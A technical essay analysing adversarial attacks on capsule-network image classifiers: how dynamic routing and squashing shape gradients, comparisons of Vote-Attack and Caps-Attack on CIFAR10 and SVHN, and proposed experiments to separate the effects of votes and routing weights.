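The identity also implies that a typical vote contributes little. In the MNIST network of Sabour and colleagues, each class receives 1,152 votes with a starting weight of 0.1 each, for a total weight of about 115. The margin loss sets a target output length of 0.9 for the correct class, which requires ‖s_j‖ = 3. The votes for that class then need to extend an average of only 3/115, or 0.026, in the direction of the sum. To remove the class, an attacker has to change many such votes or a few unusually long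 ones.

### Where lost weight goes

Because each primary capsule's coefficients sum to 1, weight that the true class loses goes to other classes. The strongest wrong class may not benefit, since the weight may spread over all nine. The added weight lengthens a class's output vector only if the votes that gain weight point in the direction of that class's weighted sum. Sabour and colleagues added a "none of the above" category for CIFAR10, which can receive this weight without strengthening a wrong class.

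*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, combine vectors with a similar softmax but apply it in the other direction. In a transformer, each receiving unit divides a total weight of 1 among its inputs, so one unit can give an input almost no weight without changing the other units' weights. In a capsule network, changing a capsule's vote for the true class can change the weights of its votes for every other class.

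### An attack worked by hand

In a small example with two classes, A and B, three primary capsules each produce one vote per class, and every vote is a vector of length 1 in a plane. On a clean image of A, the three votes for A all point to 0°, while the votes for B point to 0°, 120° and 240° and cancel exactly. The attacker turns two of the votes for A to 80° and −80°, and the votes for B at 120° and 240° to 70° and −70°, without changing the length of any vote.

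In the first round every weight is 0.5. Since cos 80° = 0.174 and cos 70° = 0.342, the attacked sums have these lengths:

‖s_A‖ = 0.5 (1 + 0.174 + 0.174) = 0.674

‖s_B‖ = 0.5 (1 + 0.342 + 0.342) = 0.842

Squashing turns these into 0.31 and 0.41, so B leads before routing has changed any weight. The table gives the lengths of the output capsules in all three rounds.

| Round | A, clean | B, clean | A, attacked | B, attacked |
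|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Routing strengthens the right answer on the clean image, but on the attacked image it increases the wrong answer's lead from 0.10 to 0.21. The first capsule's agreement is 0.31 with A and 0.41 with B, and each of the other two has an agreement of 0.05 with A and 0.14 with B. All three capsules therefore shift weight to B, and by the third round their weights for B are 0.56, 0.55 and 0.55.

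The identity separates the damage to A into two parts. On the clean image, A's sum has a final length of 2.45. Turning the votes but keeping the clean weights would reduce it to 1.10, and the loss of weight reduces it further to 0.60.

Routing can also counteract an attack. Suppose the attacker turns the votes for A as before but leaves the votes for B scattered. A's length starts at 0.31 and recovers to 0.36 and then 0.42 as routing proceeds, while B's length never exceeds 0.02. Routing amplifies whatever agreement there is, so it weakens an attack that only breaks up the true class's votes but strengthens one that also lines up the votes for a wrong class.

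### Why the leader gains

In general, the class that leads in the first round also receives the largest total increase in its scores. With M classes, every starting weight is 1/M, so the votes for class j add up to M s_j. Their total agreement with the class output is M s_j · v_j = M n³/(1 + n²), where n = ‖s_j‖, and this grows with n. The winner can still change later, because the softmax acts on each capsule separately and some capsules may give more weight to a different class.

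Routing seldom changes the predicted class on clean digits. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) compared two ways of reading the answer from a capsule network trained on MNIST. One picks the class with the longest unweighted sum of votes, before routing, and the other picks the class to which routing gives the most total weight. Both were right on 95.75% of images, both were wrong on 2.50%, and exactly one was right on the remaining 1.75%. The two methods could disagree more often on adversarial images, which usually lie close to a class boundary, where small changes in weight matter more.

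Paik and colleagues also wrote the update of the weights in a form that exposes the feedback:

c_ij(next) = c_ij exp(a_ij) / Σ_k c_ik exp(a_ik)

Here a_ij = û_j|i · v_j is the agreement. Each round multiplies the ratio of an input capsule's weights for two classes by the exponential of the difference in agreement. The capsule can keep its weight divided between the two classes indefinitely only if it agrees equally with both. Otherwise the larger weight pulls the output capsule towards the input capsule's vote, which raises the agreement further. When Paik and colleagues ran ten rounds, most weights fell to about 0 and a few rose to about 1.

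This appears to conflict with the tiny score changes that Sabour and colleagues reported. The number of capsules may explain the difference. If 1,152 votes contribute equally, each extends only about 0.026 along their sum. Its agreement with a correct output capsule of length 0.9 is then about 0.9 × 0.026 = 0.023, and two updates raise its weight only from 0.100 to 0.104. Paik and colleagues pooled the output of a 34-layer ResNet, which presumably left 32 capsules of 16 numbers each. An average vote then has to extend 0.94 along the sum, so its score rises by about 0.85 per round, enough to bring its weight close to 1 within ten rounds. The three-capsule example above has strong feedback for the same reason. In a network with over a thousand capsules, routing can amplify an attack this much only if a few long votes dominate the sum.

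### Routing as clustering

When Hinton and colleagues introduced EM routing, they argued that the squashing function in the 2017 procedure prevents the routing from minimising "any sensible objective function". They also objected that the procedure measures agreement with a cosine, which saturates at 1 and so hardly distinguishes good agreement from very good agreement.

Two papers have since supplied objectives, at least in part. Wang and Liu (2018), in *An Optimization View on Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, treat routing as clustering, in which each class has a centre and each capsule divides its weight among the centres. Their objective is

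−Σ_ij w_j c_ij (û_j|i · d_j) + α KL(C ‖ C_old)

where d_j is the direction of output capsule j and w_j is its length. The first term is low when votes with a large weight point along their class's centre. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights depart from those of the previous round. With α = 1, minimising first over the directions and then over the weights reproduces the steps of dynamic routing. Wang and Liu note one gap, which is that the objective doesn't explain how the procedure updates w_j.

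The second term limits how far the weights can move in one round but does not pull them back towards equality, so small differences accumulate. Wang and Liu's own version replaces it with an entropy term that favours even weights in every round. It also divides each matrix W_ij by its overall size, so no agreement can exceed 1 if the primary capsules have length at most 1. The ratio between two of a capsule's weights then cannot exceed e^(2/α), or 7.4 for α = 1, which limits how much weight an attacker can gain by lengthening votes. They did not test this under attack; in their experiment, the network had to separate three simple shapes in one image.

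The clustering view has other variants. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) treats routing as a search for places where votes are dense. *Learning to compute inner consensus* (2019) makes the weights sum to 1 over the votes for one class, so weight taken from one vote goes to other votes for that class rather than to other classes.

Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, closed the gap that Wang and Liu had left. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, their objective is

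F = Σ_j (‖s_j‖ − arctan ‖s_j‖)

The slope of n − arctan n is n²/(1 + n²), which is the squashed length, so the slope of F with respect to c_ij is û_j|i · v_j, the agreement that routing adds to the score. Each round is therefore an uphill step on F. Because F is convex in the weights, it lies above its tangents, so a step that increases the tangent approximation increases F by at least as much. A convex function on this set of weights has its maximum at a corner, where every capsule gives all its weight to one class. This agrees with the extreme weights that Paik and colleagues observed.

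Ye and colleagues thereby answer the objection that routing has no objective, but their objective offers no protection against an attack because F contains no term for the true class. In the attacked example, routing increases F as intended, from 0.223 to 0.230 and then 0.242, while the wrong class pulls ahead. EM routing has the same weakness. Every step lowers a single quantity, the free energy, which measures how well clusters fit the votes, even when an attacker has changed them.

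Saturation has mixed consequences for an attack. Turning a perfectly aligned vote by 10° reduces its contribution by only 1.5%, so dynamic routing tolerates small disturbances of the true class's votes. EM routing measures agreement by the logarithm of a cluster's spread. If a perturbation widens a very tight cluster tenfold, the cost rises by 2.3 in each of the sixteen dimensions for every fully assigned vote, even if the cluster remains tight in absolute terms. A small disturbance could therefore weaken a capsule in EM routing more than one in dynamic routing, but the attacker must also gather the wrong class's votes into a tighter cluster. The formulas are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

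### Two paths for the gradient

On its way back from the loss L to the pixels, the gradient first reaches the votes and then passes through the matrices W_ij and the convolutional layers. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, split the gradient at a vote into two parts:

∂L/∂û_m|i = (∂L/∂v_m)(∂v_m/∂s_m) c_im + Σ_j (∂L/∂v_j)(∂v_j/∂s_j) û_j|i (∂c_ij/∂û_m|i)

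The first part is the effect of moving the vote while all weights stay fixed. The second part is the effect of the changed weights, and it includes every class because raising a capsule's weight for one class lowers its weights for the others. To compute the second part, the attacker has to backpropagate through all the rounds of routing.

Gu and Tresp argue that the second part changes the gradient by little more than a constant factor, so that

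∂L/∂û_m|i ≈ C (∂L/∂v_m)(∂v_m/∂s_m) c_im

One can check this by hand in the attacked example. If the two turned votes for A move slightly back into line, A's output gains on B's at a rate of 1.16 per unit of cosine, with 0.59 coming from the votes and 0.57 from the weights. For the two turned votes for B, the rate is 1.19, with 0.58 from the votes and 0.61 from the weights. The path through the weights roughly doubles both rates, so it barely changes the direction of the gradient. Scaling the gradient by a constant of about 2 doesn't affect attacks that use only its signs, such as FGSM.

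Gu and Tresp's evidence comes from training. On MNIST, they plotted the gradients at randomly chosen votes with and without the second part, and the curves were similar. They then trained networks that treated the coefficients as constants in the backward pass.

| Test accuracy (%) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts of the gradient | 99.41 | 92.12 | 91.32 | 74.64 |
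| First part only | 99.29 | 91.53 | 90.75 | 74.26 |

Dropping the second part lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and on CIFAR10 the difference was well within the variation between runs. But training averages over many images, so it may tolerate errors that would misdirect an attack on a single image.

Gu and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that routing obfuscates the gradients an attacker uses, and described replacing the routing in the backward pass as "non-trivial". But if the 2019 approximation holds, a simple replacement is to run the routing normally, then hold its final coefficients constant when computing the gradient. In that case, the loop itself could not be misleading the attack, and any obfuscation would have to come from the values of the coefficients, the squashing or the loss.

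### How softmax and squashing can starve an attack

The coefficients can bring both parts of the gradient close to zero. The first part contains the factor c_im, so a vote with almost no weight passes on almost no gradient. The second depends on the derivative of the softmax. For a capsule's own score this is c(1 − c), which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.02 when c is 0.98. The gradient then shows an attacker little benefit in moving the wrong class's votes, even though a larger change could bring them into agreement and restore their weight.

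Squashing adds a second obstacle. If n is the length of s_j, the slope of the squashed length is 2n/(1 + n²)², so a 1% change in n changes the output length by 2/(1 + n²) percent.

| n | Output length | Slope | Relative sensitivity, 2/(1 + n²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

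The slope is close to zero for very short and very long vectors. Gu and colleagues take the logarithm of the output length in their attack, so the attack depends instead on the relative sensitivity, which is close to zero only for very long vectors.

The earlier example with votes of length 2 combines both effects. In the third round, A's output has a length of 0.97 and A holds nearly all the weight. If the weights stay fixed, moving a vote for A along the output capsule changes the output's length at a rate of only about 0.01. The rates for the votes for B are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. With even weights and at the steepest part of the squashing curve, the rate would be 0.32.

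Unequal shrinkage of the gradient can hinder an attack more than a gradient that is small everywhere, because an attack that uses only signs can still follow a small gradient. The margin loss trains the true class towards n = 3 or more and the others towards n = 1/3 or less. At n = 3 and n = 1/3, the relative sensitivities are 0.2 and 1.8. Suppose raising one pixel by a step would lengthen the wrong class's sum by 1% and the true class's by 5%. This makes misclassification less likely, because the true class's sum grows faster. However, the logarithm of the output length rises by about 0.018 for the wrong class and only 0.010 for the true one. With two classes, an attack on these logarithms would therefore raise the pixel, which is the wrong choice.

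The clean three-capsule example shows complete starvation when the attacker can turn the votes but not change their lengths. All the votes for A point the same way, where the cosine is flat, so to first order a small turn does not shorten A. The votes for B sum to zero, where squashing is flat, so a small turn does not lengthen B to first order either. The agreements, and hence the weights, are also unchanged to first order. The gradient of the output lengths with respect to the six vote angles is therefore exactly zero, yet turning the votes by at most 80° produces the attacked example, in which B wins. PGD's random start would normally move the attacker off this exact point, so a real network would have to be flat over a wider region to defeat PGD.

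Mitterreiter and colleagues describe another kind of starvation, in which capsules between the first and last layers die during training. The gradient of a matrix is proportional to the capsule it multiplies, and the gradient reaching that capsule is proportional to the matrix. Once the matrix and the capsule are both near zero, neither recovers. In networks with five capsule layers trained on shifted digits, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead.

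Dead capsules probably matter little for the networks in most attack studies, which route only once, from primary capsules to classes. All the primary capsules stayed active in the five-layer networks. A dead capsule also casts hardly any vote, so it removes a path for the attack as well as the gradient along that path.

Squashing makes attacks on the votes harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues' Vote-Attack squashes the average of the votes instead of their routed sum. Their network has 1,024 primary capsules, so with equal routing weights of 0.1, the sum is 102 times as long as the average. If the sum's length is 3, the average's length is 0.03, and the relative sensitivity there is 2.0 instead of 0.2. The attack therefore avoids both the routing and the flat part of the squashing curve. If it succeeds where an attack on the output capsules fails, the cause could be either the missing routing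 or the higher sensitivity.

### Which votes an attacker can reach

The worked examples move each vote freely, which no attacker can do. A primary capsule in the MNIST network holds eight numbers, and its ten votes contain 160 numbers. The matrices W_ij turn any change in the eight numbers into changes in all ten votes. Across the network, 784 pixels determine 9,216 capsule values, which determine 184,320 vote values. So a change that turns one of a capsule's votes away from the true class may also turn another of its votes away from the wrong class the attacker intends.

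These constraints could make a network robust if the matrices tied the votes together in a helpful way, but neither routing nor the margin loss requires this. The margin loss rewards correct lengths on training images and does not limit how fast votes turn as the pixels change. Only measurements on a trained network can show how far the votes turn within a given limit ε, and whether the change comes from a few long votes or hundreds of ordinary ones.

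## Measurements of the votes inside an attacked network

Gu and colleagues made the main measurement of how far votes turn under attack. They recorded the votes and coupling coefficients of a trained capsule network on clean images, then again on adversarial ones.

### The measurement

Gu and colleagues measured the votes in the ResNet18-based network with dynamic routing, which was trained on CIFAR10 and classified 92.8% of clean test images correctly. Each image produces 1,024 votes per class, so the 10,000 test images give about ten million votes for the true classes alone. For each of these votes, they computed cos(v_j, û_j|i), the cosine of the angle between the vote and the final output capsule of its class.

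They sorted the votes by cosine into 100 bins, each 0.02 wide. For each bin, they recorded the share of votes it contained, the average length of those votes and their average coupling coefficient. They did this for the true class and for the wrong class with the largest output.

Two PGD attacks generated the adversarial images. Caps-Attack, which targets the output capsules, reduced accuracy to 17.3%, and Vote-Attack, which targets the average of the votes, reduced it to 4.83%.

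Gu and colleagues interpret a positive cosine as a primary capsule's vote for a class, a negative cosine as a vote against it, and a zero cosine as an abstention. This fits the earlier identity for the length of a class's sum, in which a vote with a negative cosine subtracts from that length. However, a vote against one class does not indicate how the capsule votes on the others, and a capsule can vote for several classes at once.

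### What changed under attack

On clean images, most votes for the true class are positive, meaning that they have a positive cosine with the output capsule. Under Caps-Attack, the cosines cluster around zero, so most votes are nearly at right angles to the output capsule they form. Gu and colleagues call these votes "invalid" because they have almost no effect on the prediction. For the strongest wrong class, the attack mainly changes the positive votes, making them longer and increasing their coupling coefficients.

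Both changes are larger under Vote-Attack than under Caps-Attack. The true class has more negative votes and fewer positive ones. For the strongest wrong class, votes with a cosine near 1 grow even longer and gain even more weight. A larger perturbation does not explain the difference, because the average L2 norm among images that both attacks fooled was nearly the same, at 1.10 for Caps-Attack and 1.12 for Vote-Attack.

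Gu and colleagues plot and describe these shifts without stating how large they are. They conclude that adversarial images mislead capsule networks "by manipulating the votes". In one sense this must be true of any successful attack on such a network, because the image influences the output only through the votes.

The measurements suggest that an attack makes the true class's votes less aligned and the wrong class's votes longer and more heavily weighted. The form of the change was less predictable, because an attack could instead have shortened the true class's votes without changing their directions, or raised the wrong class's output by aligning its votes without lengthening them.

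### From the three curves to the output

The cosine is almost constant within a bin, so one can rewrite the length identity bin by bin:

‖s_j‖ ≈ N Σ_b p_b · cos_b · m_b

Here N is the number of votes for the class (1,024), p_b is the share of them in bin b, cos_b is the cosine at the middle of the bin, and m_b is the bin's average of c_ij ‖û_j|i‖, the weight of a vote times its length. The output depends on m_b as well as p_b, because a small group of long, heavily weighted votes can outweigh hundreds of short ones.

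The output depends heavily on the exact position of the peak near zero. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are about a thousand votes, each with length 0.2 and weight 0.1. An average cosine of 0.15 gives a sum of length 3.1 and an output of 0.90, which is about the value the correct class is trained to reach. If the average falls to 0.02, the output is only 0.14. But at an average of 0.05, which would look close to zero on a plot running from −1 to 1, the output is still 0.51, which can be enough to keep the class in contention.

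The plots give p_b directly, but they show average weight and average length separately, and the formula uses the average of their product. If a bin holds one vote of length 1 and weight 0.1 and another of length 3 and weight 0.3, multiplying the averages gives 0.4, but the average product is 0.5. Longer votes probably do tend to have larger weights, since Peer and colleagues point out that a long, well-aligned vote can receive a large weight even when the output capsule is barely active. The three curves therefore give only an approximate average length for the sum, and they probably understate the contribution of long positive votes.

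Indirect evidence suggests that the votes differ in strength. Gu and colleagues tried a variant of Vote-Attack that computes a separate loss for each vote, and they blame its poor results on a few very strong votes that dominate the gradient. If these votes also dominate the sum, the peak near zero describes the many votes that affect the sum least.

### A reference direction that moves

Each cosine compares a vote with an output capsule, and the attack changes both, so a cosine can fall to zero even if the vote has not changed.

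Suppose a class receives ten votes with equal weights, all pointing to 0°. Nine have length 1 and the tenth has length 10, so before weighting their sum has length 19. The attacker turns only the long vote, by 154°. Its backward component now cancels the nine short votes, so the sum shrinks to length 4.4 and points to 90°, at right angles to the short votes. A histogram would show 90% of the votes going from full agreement with the output capsule to none, even though the attacker changed only one vote.

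The same example shows that an abstaining vote can still matter. The nine short votes add nothing to the length of the new sum, but removing all of them would increase that length from 4.4 to 10, because they partly cancel the long vote. It is therefore reasonable to call one short vote among a thousand invalid, but it can be quite wrong to say the same of a large group of them.

Two further measurements would show how much of the shift comes from the votes themselves. The first is the angle between each attacked vote and the same capsule's vote on the clean image. The second is the cosine between each attacked vote and the clean output capsule, which serves as a fixed reference direction.

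Because the output capsule is a weighted sum of the votes, the cosines are also biased towards positive values, even when the votes do not agree. For 1,024 votes of equal length and weight pointing in random directions, the average cosine would be about 0.03. This small bias grows when a few long votes dominate the sum. If each cosine is counted in proportion to its vote's weight and length, the average can never be negative, because it is proportional to the length of the sum. So if an attack makes the cosines of most votes for the true class negative, the remaining votes must be longer, have more weight or align more closely with the output capsule than the negative ones oppose it.

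Random votes would also produce a peak at zero, because most directions in sixteen dimensions are close to perpendicular to any given one. About two thirds of random votes would have a cosine between −0.25 and 0.25, and about 30% would fall between −0.1 and 0.1. If the attack had simply scattered the true class's votes, the peak should be roughly this wide. A much narrower peak would need another explanation, such as groups of votes that point sideways and cancel each other.

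### What the averages hide

Each bin pools votes from thousands of images, so the same average could arise if every image lost half of its positive votes or if half of the images lost all of theirs and the rest lost none. This difference matters for a defence, because an attacked image would reliably keep some sound votes only in the first case.

The images certainly differ in whether the attack worked. Gu and colleagues do not say whether their plots leave out failed attacks. If the plots include them, the network still classified 17.3% of the images in the Caps-Attack averages correctly, against 4.83% for Vote-Attack. Suppose the votes look much as they do on clean images when an attack fails, and both attacks have the same effect when they succeed. Vote-Attack would still show fewer positive votes for the true class, only because its average contains fewer failures. Comparing only images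 that both attacks fool would remove this problem, and Gu and colleagues did this when they compared perturbation sizes.

The results for the strongest wrong class also involve a selection effect. On a clean image that the network classifies correctly, this class is the runner-up. On an image that the attack has caused the network to misclassify, it is the winner, and it may be a different class. If a cat image has "dog" as its runner-up before the attack and is classified as "frog" afterward, the plots compare the dog votes before the attack with the frog votes after it. A winning class also needs a longer sum than a runner-up usually has, so its votes must on the whole be longer, heavier or better aligned. Gu and colleagues show that length and weight both rise. Tracking the eventual winner for each image before and after the attack would show how much the attack changed that class's votes.

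### Separating corrupted votes from corrupted weights

Gu and colleagues conclude that adversarial images change both the votes and their weights. Recording both cannot show how much of the damage comes from the changed weights.

Swapping votes and coefficients between a clean and an adversarial pass could separate their effects on the output. The experimenter runs the network on a clean image and on its adversarial version, saves the votes and final coefficients from both passes, and then computes the output capsules using the votes from one pass and the coefficients from the other. Gu and colleagues report no such test, but the earlier three-capsule example, in which an attacker turns the votes so that class B beats the true class A, shows what it might reveal.

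| Votes | Weights | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.86 | 0 |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Attacked | Even | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The attacked votes are sufficient to cause the error, because B still wins in the last row, where the weights are even and routing has no influence. Putting the clean weights into the attacked pass restores the right answer, but this doesn't show that the attacked weights caused the error. The clean weights come from an image that the network had already classified as A, so they favor A.

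A swap test on a real network would therefore need the even-weight condition as a control. Another useful control would be to swap in weights from a different clean image of the same class. If these restore the correct prediction as often as the image's own clean weights do, the recovery comes from a general preference for the class, not from undoing what the attack did to that image.

The weights probably have little effect in this network, because routing barely changes them when about a thousand votes contribute equally. A rise in the average coefficient can therefore be visible on a plot without changing the result much.

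Peer and colleagues found nearly even weights on clean images in a smaller network with dynamic routing. They scored the weights from 0, when they are perfectly even, to 1, when each capsule gives all its weight to one capsule in the next layer. The score was 0.01 or 0.02 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and smallNORB, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for EM routing. With ten classes, a capsule that gives one class a weight of 0.20 and the other nine about 0.09 each scores roughly 0.02. However, the published score is an average over capsules, so it would also be 0.02 if 2% of the capsules gave all their weight to one class and the rest stayed even. Those few capsules could give routing real influence over the outcome if their votes were long.

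### Other networks and later work

The histograms cover one architecture, one dataset and one perturbation limit. Gu and colleagues also ran both attacks on SVHN but published no histograms for that dataset. The method does not apply directly to EM routing, where the equivalent measurement would be the spread of each cluster before and after the attack.

The earlier *Capsule Networks Robustness against Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations* (De Marco, 2020) plotted the coupling coefficients of DeepCaps for one adversarial image from MNIST and one from CIFAR10, next to the network's outputs with and without routing. Plotting images individually avoids the problem of pooling, but two images cannot show what is typical.

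Most later studies have either examined the routing coefficients without an attack or measured only accuracy under attack. Mitterreiter and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of every coefficient over a validation set of distorted digits. The standard deviation shows which coefficients respond to the image and which hardly change, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with adversarial images. *CapsFake* includes a histogram of coefficients for its detector of edited pictures and credits the routing with "enhancing robustness", but the histogram comes from the ordinary test set, so it does not show how the coefficients behave under attack.

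*MSPCaps* (2025) proposes a routing block that selects the most coherent capsules for voting. Its robustness test on CIFAR10 measures accuracy under FGSM and ten steps of BIM, but not the votes. The large version of the network stays accurate as the perturbation grows, while the smallest is less accurate than the original capsule network once ε exceeds 0.01. These results do not show whether the selection step rejected corrupted votes or the larger network produced fewer of them.

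The closest parallel comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention weights to decide how much each patch contributes. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (Gu, 2023) describes experiments that altered single patches and mapped the attention before and after. The network gave naturally corrupted patches little weight and still recognised the object, but when the change was adversarial, attention moved to the altered patch and the network made a mistake.

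Those experiments included a random-noise control, which the capsule measurement lacks. Random noise with the same limit of 0.031 would also disturb a capsule network's votes somewhat, so a histogram for noisy images would show how much of the shift towards zero is specific to an attack.

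## Attacks aimed at the votes instead of the output

Changing the attack can show whether routing protects a network, which recording the votes under attack cannot. Gu and colleagues attacked the same capsule networks both through the routing and around it. If routing protects the network, it should undo part of a perturbation computed without it, so the attack that bypasses routing should be less effective. If routing only hides the gradient, bypassing it should make the attack more effective.

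They expected it to help. They saw routing as the main difference between the capsule network and ResNet18, and conjectured that the capsule network did better under PGD because routing obfuscates the gradients.

### Two objectives

Both attacks search for the perturbation within the limit that maximises the cross-entropy loss of the true class. They differ only in the score Z_j they assign to class j.

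Caps-Attack: Z_j = log ‖v_j‖

Vote-Attack: Z_j = log ‖g(ū_j)‖, where ū_j = (1/N) Σ_i û_j|i

N is the number of primary capsules, so ū_j is the plain average of the votes for class j. The softmax in the loss cancels the logarithm, so the goal of Caps-Attack is to reduce the true class's share of the total output length. Vote-Attack has the same goal for the squashed averages.

Vote-Attack skips routing only while computing the perturbation. The perturbed image then goes through the complete network, and the attack succeeds only if the output after routing is wrong. It can work because changing the votes also changes the coupling coefficients that routing computes from them.

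In the first round of routing all the weights are equal, so the sum for each class is about 102 times this average. Vote-Attack is therefore an attack on the first round of routing with every sum divided by about 102.

### Results on undefended networks

Gu and colleagues combined both objectives with six standard attacks. One of them, the momentum iterative method (MIM), is a variant of BIM that carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. The first four attacks in the table use an L∞ limit of 0.031 on CIFAR10 and 0.047 on SVHN, and the last two use an L2 limit of 1.0. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. "Caps" and "Votes" stand for Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack on the capsule network.

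| Attack | CIFAR10: ResNet18 | CIFAR10: Caps | CIFAR10: Votes | SVHN: ResNet18 | SVHN: Caps | SVHN: Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6 | 44.55 | 26.21 | 14.57 | 58.32 | 49.16 |
| BIM | 0.15 | 24.43 | 8.12 | 2.9 | 50.25 | 31.46 |
| MIM | 0 | 21.69 | 9.20 | 0.06 | 40.09 | 14.22 |
| PGD | 0 | 17.3 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 26.55 | 20.83 | 3.05 | 45.76 | 39.31 |
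| Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | 18.91 | 6.66 | 2.16 | 44.29 | 27.94 |

Vote-Attack succeeded more often than Caps-Attack in all twelve comparisons. Each extra success is an adversarial image that Caps-Attack failed to find, even though it was within the perturbation limit. So at least 72% of the CIFAR10 images and 77% of the SVHN images that survived PGD through the routing had an adversarial image within that limit, and they appeared robust only because the search missed it.

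The BIM and FGSM results show how poor the search through the routing was. A single FGSM step computed from the votes lowered the capsule network's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 26.21%, close to the 24.43% left by ten BIM steps through the routing. On SVHN, the single step lowered accuracy slightly more than the ten steps did (to 49.16%, against 50.25%).

Gu and colleagues suggest that Vote-Attack's gradients also point in a more consistent direction from step to step, so that ten BIM steps add up to a larger change. Their evidence is weak. On CIFAR10 they report an average L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) of 43.68 and an average L2 norm of 0.6753. These figures cannot both be right, because with 3,072 pixel values the L1 norm is at most √3072 (about 55.4) times the L2 norm, or 37.4. On SVHN, where the figures are consistent, the L1 norm was only 6% higher for Vote-Attack (35.06)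 than for Caps-Attack (32.99).

Bypassing the routing also makes the attack faster, though only slightly with PGD. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, generating a PGD example took 472 milliseconds through the routing and 415 without it, a 12% reduction. DeepFool's time fell by about half, from 608 to 295 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues describe routing as the most computationally intensive part of a capsule network, but under PGD the backbone and the votes evidently took most of the time.

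### Routing or squashing

Caps-Attack missed many adversarial images, but the results do not establish that routing was the reason, because Vote-Attack also avoids the flat part of the squashing curve.

Leaving the flat part can redirect an attack considerably. Suppose a network has reached the targets of its margin loss, with an output length of 0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the other nine. The true class then has half of the total length. Given the relative sensitivities worked out earlier (0.2 for the true class and 1.8 for the others), shrinking the true class's sum by 1% raises the Caps-Attack loss by 0.001, while lengthening all nine wrong sums by 1% raises it by 0.009. The gradient therefore gives nine times as much weight to building up the wrong classes as to weakening the right one, and that weight is spread over nine classes.

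If the weights stayed even, Vote-Attack would shrink all ten sums by a factor of 102. Squashing turns the length n of a very short vector into roughly n², so each class's probability becomes its share of the squared lengths, and the factor of 102 cancels. The true class now has 90% of the total. Shortening its sum by 1% raises the loss by 0.002, and so does lengthening the other nine sums together by 1%. The two goals now count equally, but routing did not cause this difference from the unshrunk case.

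Separating the causes would take four attacks, of which Gu and colleagues ran two.

| | Squashing in its usual range | Squashing avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient passes through all rounds | Caps-Attack: 17.3% | Attack on log ‖s_j‖: not reported |
| Gradient uses the first round only | Attack on log ‖g(s_j)‖ with even weights: not reported | Vote-Attack: 4.83% |

Two years earlier, Michels and colleagues ran an attack close to the one missing from the top row. Their logits undo the squashing, and their gradients pass through the routing. On CIFAR10, their Carlini–Wagner attack reached a random wrong class with an average L2 change of 0.23. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the same attack with log ‖v_j‖ as the logit was allowed a change of 1.0 and any wrong class, but still failed on 18.91% of images. The networks and settings differ, but the comparison hints that squashing hindered the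 attack more than routing did. Gu and Tresp's earlier finding that the path through the coefficients changes the gradient by little more than a constant factor also points to squashing.

Athalye and colleagues advise replacing a troublesome component only in the backward pass, which suggests another possible test. Replacing it in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence they studied and many times less effective against another. Vote-Attack drops the routing from both passes. This probably works because routing seldom changes the predicted class, so the unrouted average approximates the output well. An attacker could instead hold the final coefficients fixed in the backward pass only. The squashing would then stay as it is in Caps-Attack, so any gain over that attack would have to come from bypassing the routing loop. Gu and colleagues did not report trying this.

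### Two variants

Gu and colleagues also tried two other ways of attacking the votes on CIFAR10, both with PGD and both without routing.

One variant of the attack squashes each vote separately before averaging. It left the network with 4.06% accuracy, so it is about as effective as the standard version, given that the result varied by 1.12 points between runs.

The other variant computes a separate loss for each primary capsule's set of votes and averages the 1,024 losses. It left 43.31%, so it was much weaker even than Caps-Attack. Since a few very strong votes dominate the gradient, the attack concentrates its limited perturbation on the capsules that cast them. The published formula for this variant also lacks the logarithm. If the squashed lengths enter the loss directly, a short vote's influence on the gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, which would favour strong votes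 further.

Averaging the losses may have a deeper problem. The network adds up votes before it compares classes, so an attacker needs to change the sum. A capsule that already votes for the wrong class can raise the average loss by becoming even more wrong, while hundreds of others still vote for the true class. The failure of this variant shows that leaving out the routing is not enough to make an attack strong, because the substitute objective also has to resemble the quantity that decides the prediction.

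### Targeted attacks and shifted images

For their targeted attacks, Gu and colleagues chose a random wrong class as the target for each image. On CIFAR10, PGD succeeded on 65.94% of images when it attacked the output capsules and 75.35% when it attacked the votes. On SVHN, the rates were 68.94% and 91.68%. Against ResNet18, targeted PGD succeeded on 99.97% of CIFAR10 images and 99.78% of SVHN images.

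The capsule network therefore kept more of its advantage in the targeted test than in the untargeted one, especially on CIFAR10, where a quarter of the targeted attacks on the votes still failed. The network may really be more resistant to targeted attacks, or effective perturbations may exist but be hard to find even with Vote-Attack, since getting votes to agree on a chosen class is harder than weakening agreement on the true one.

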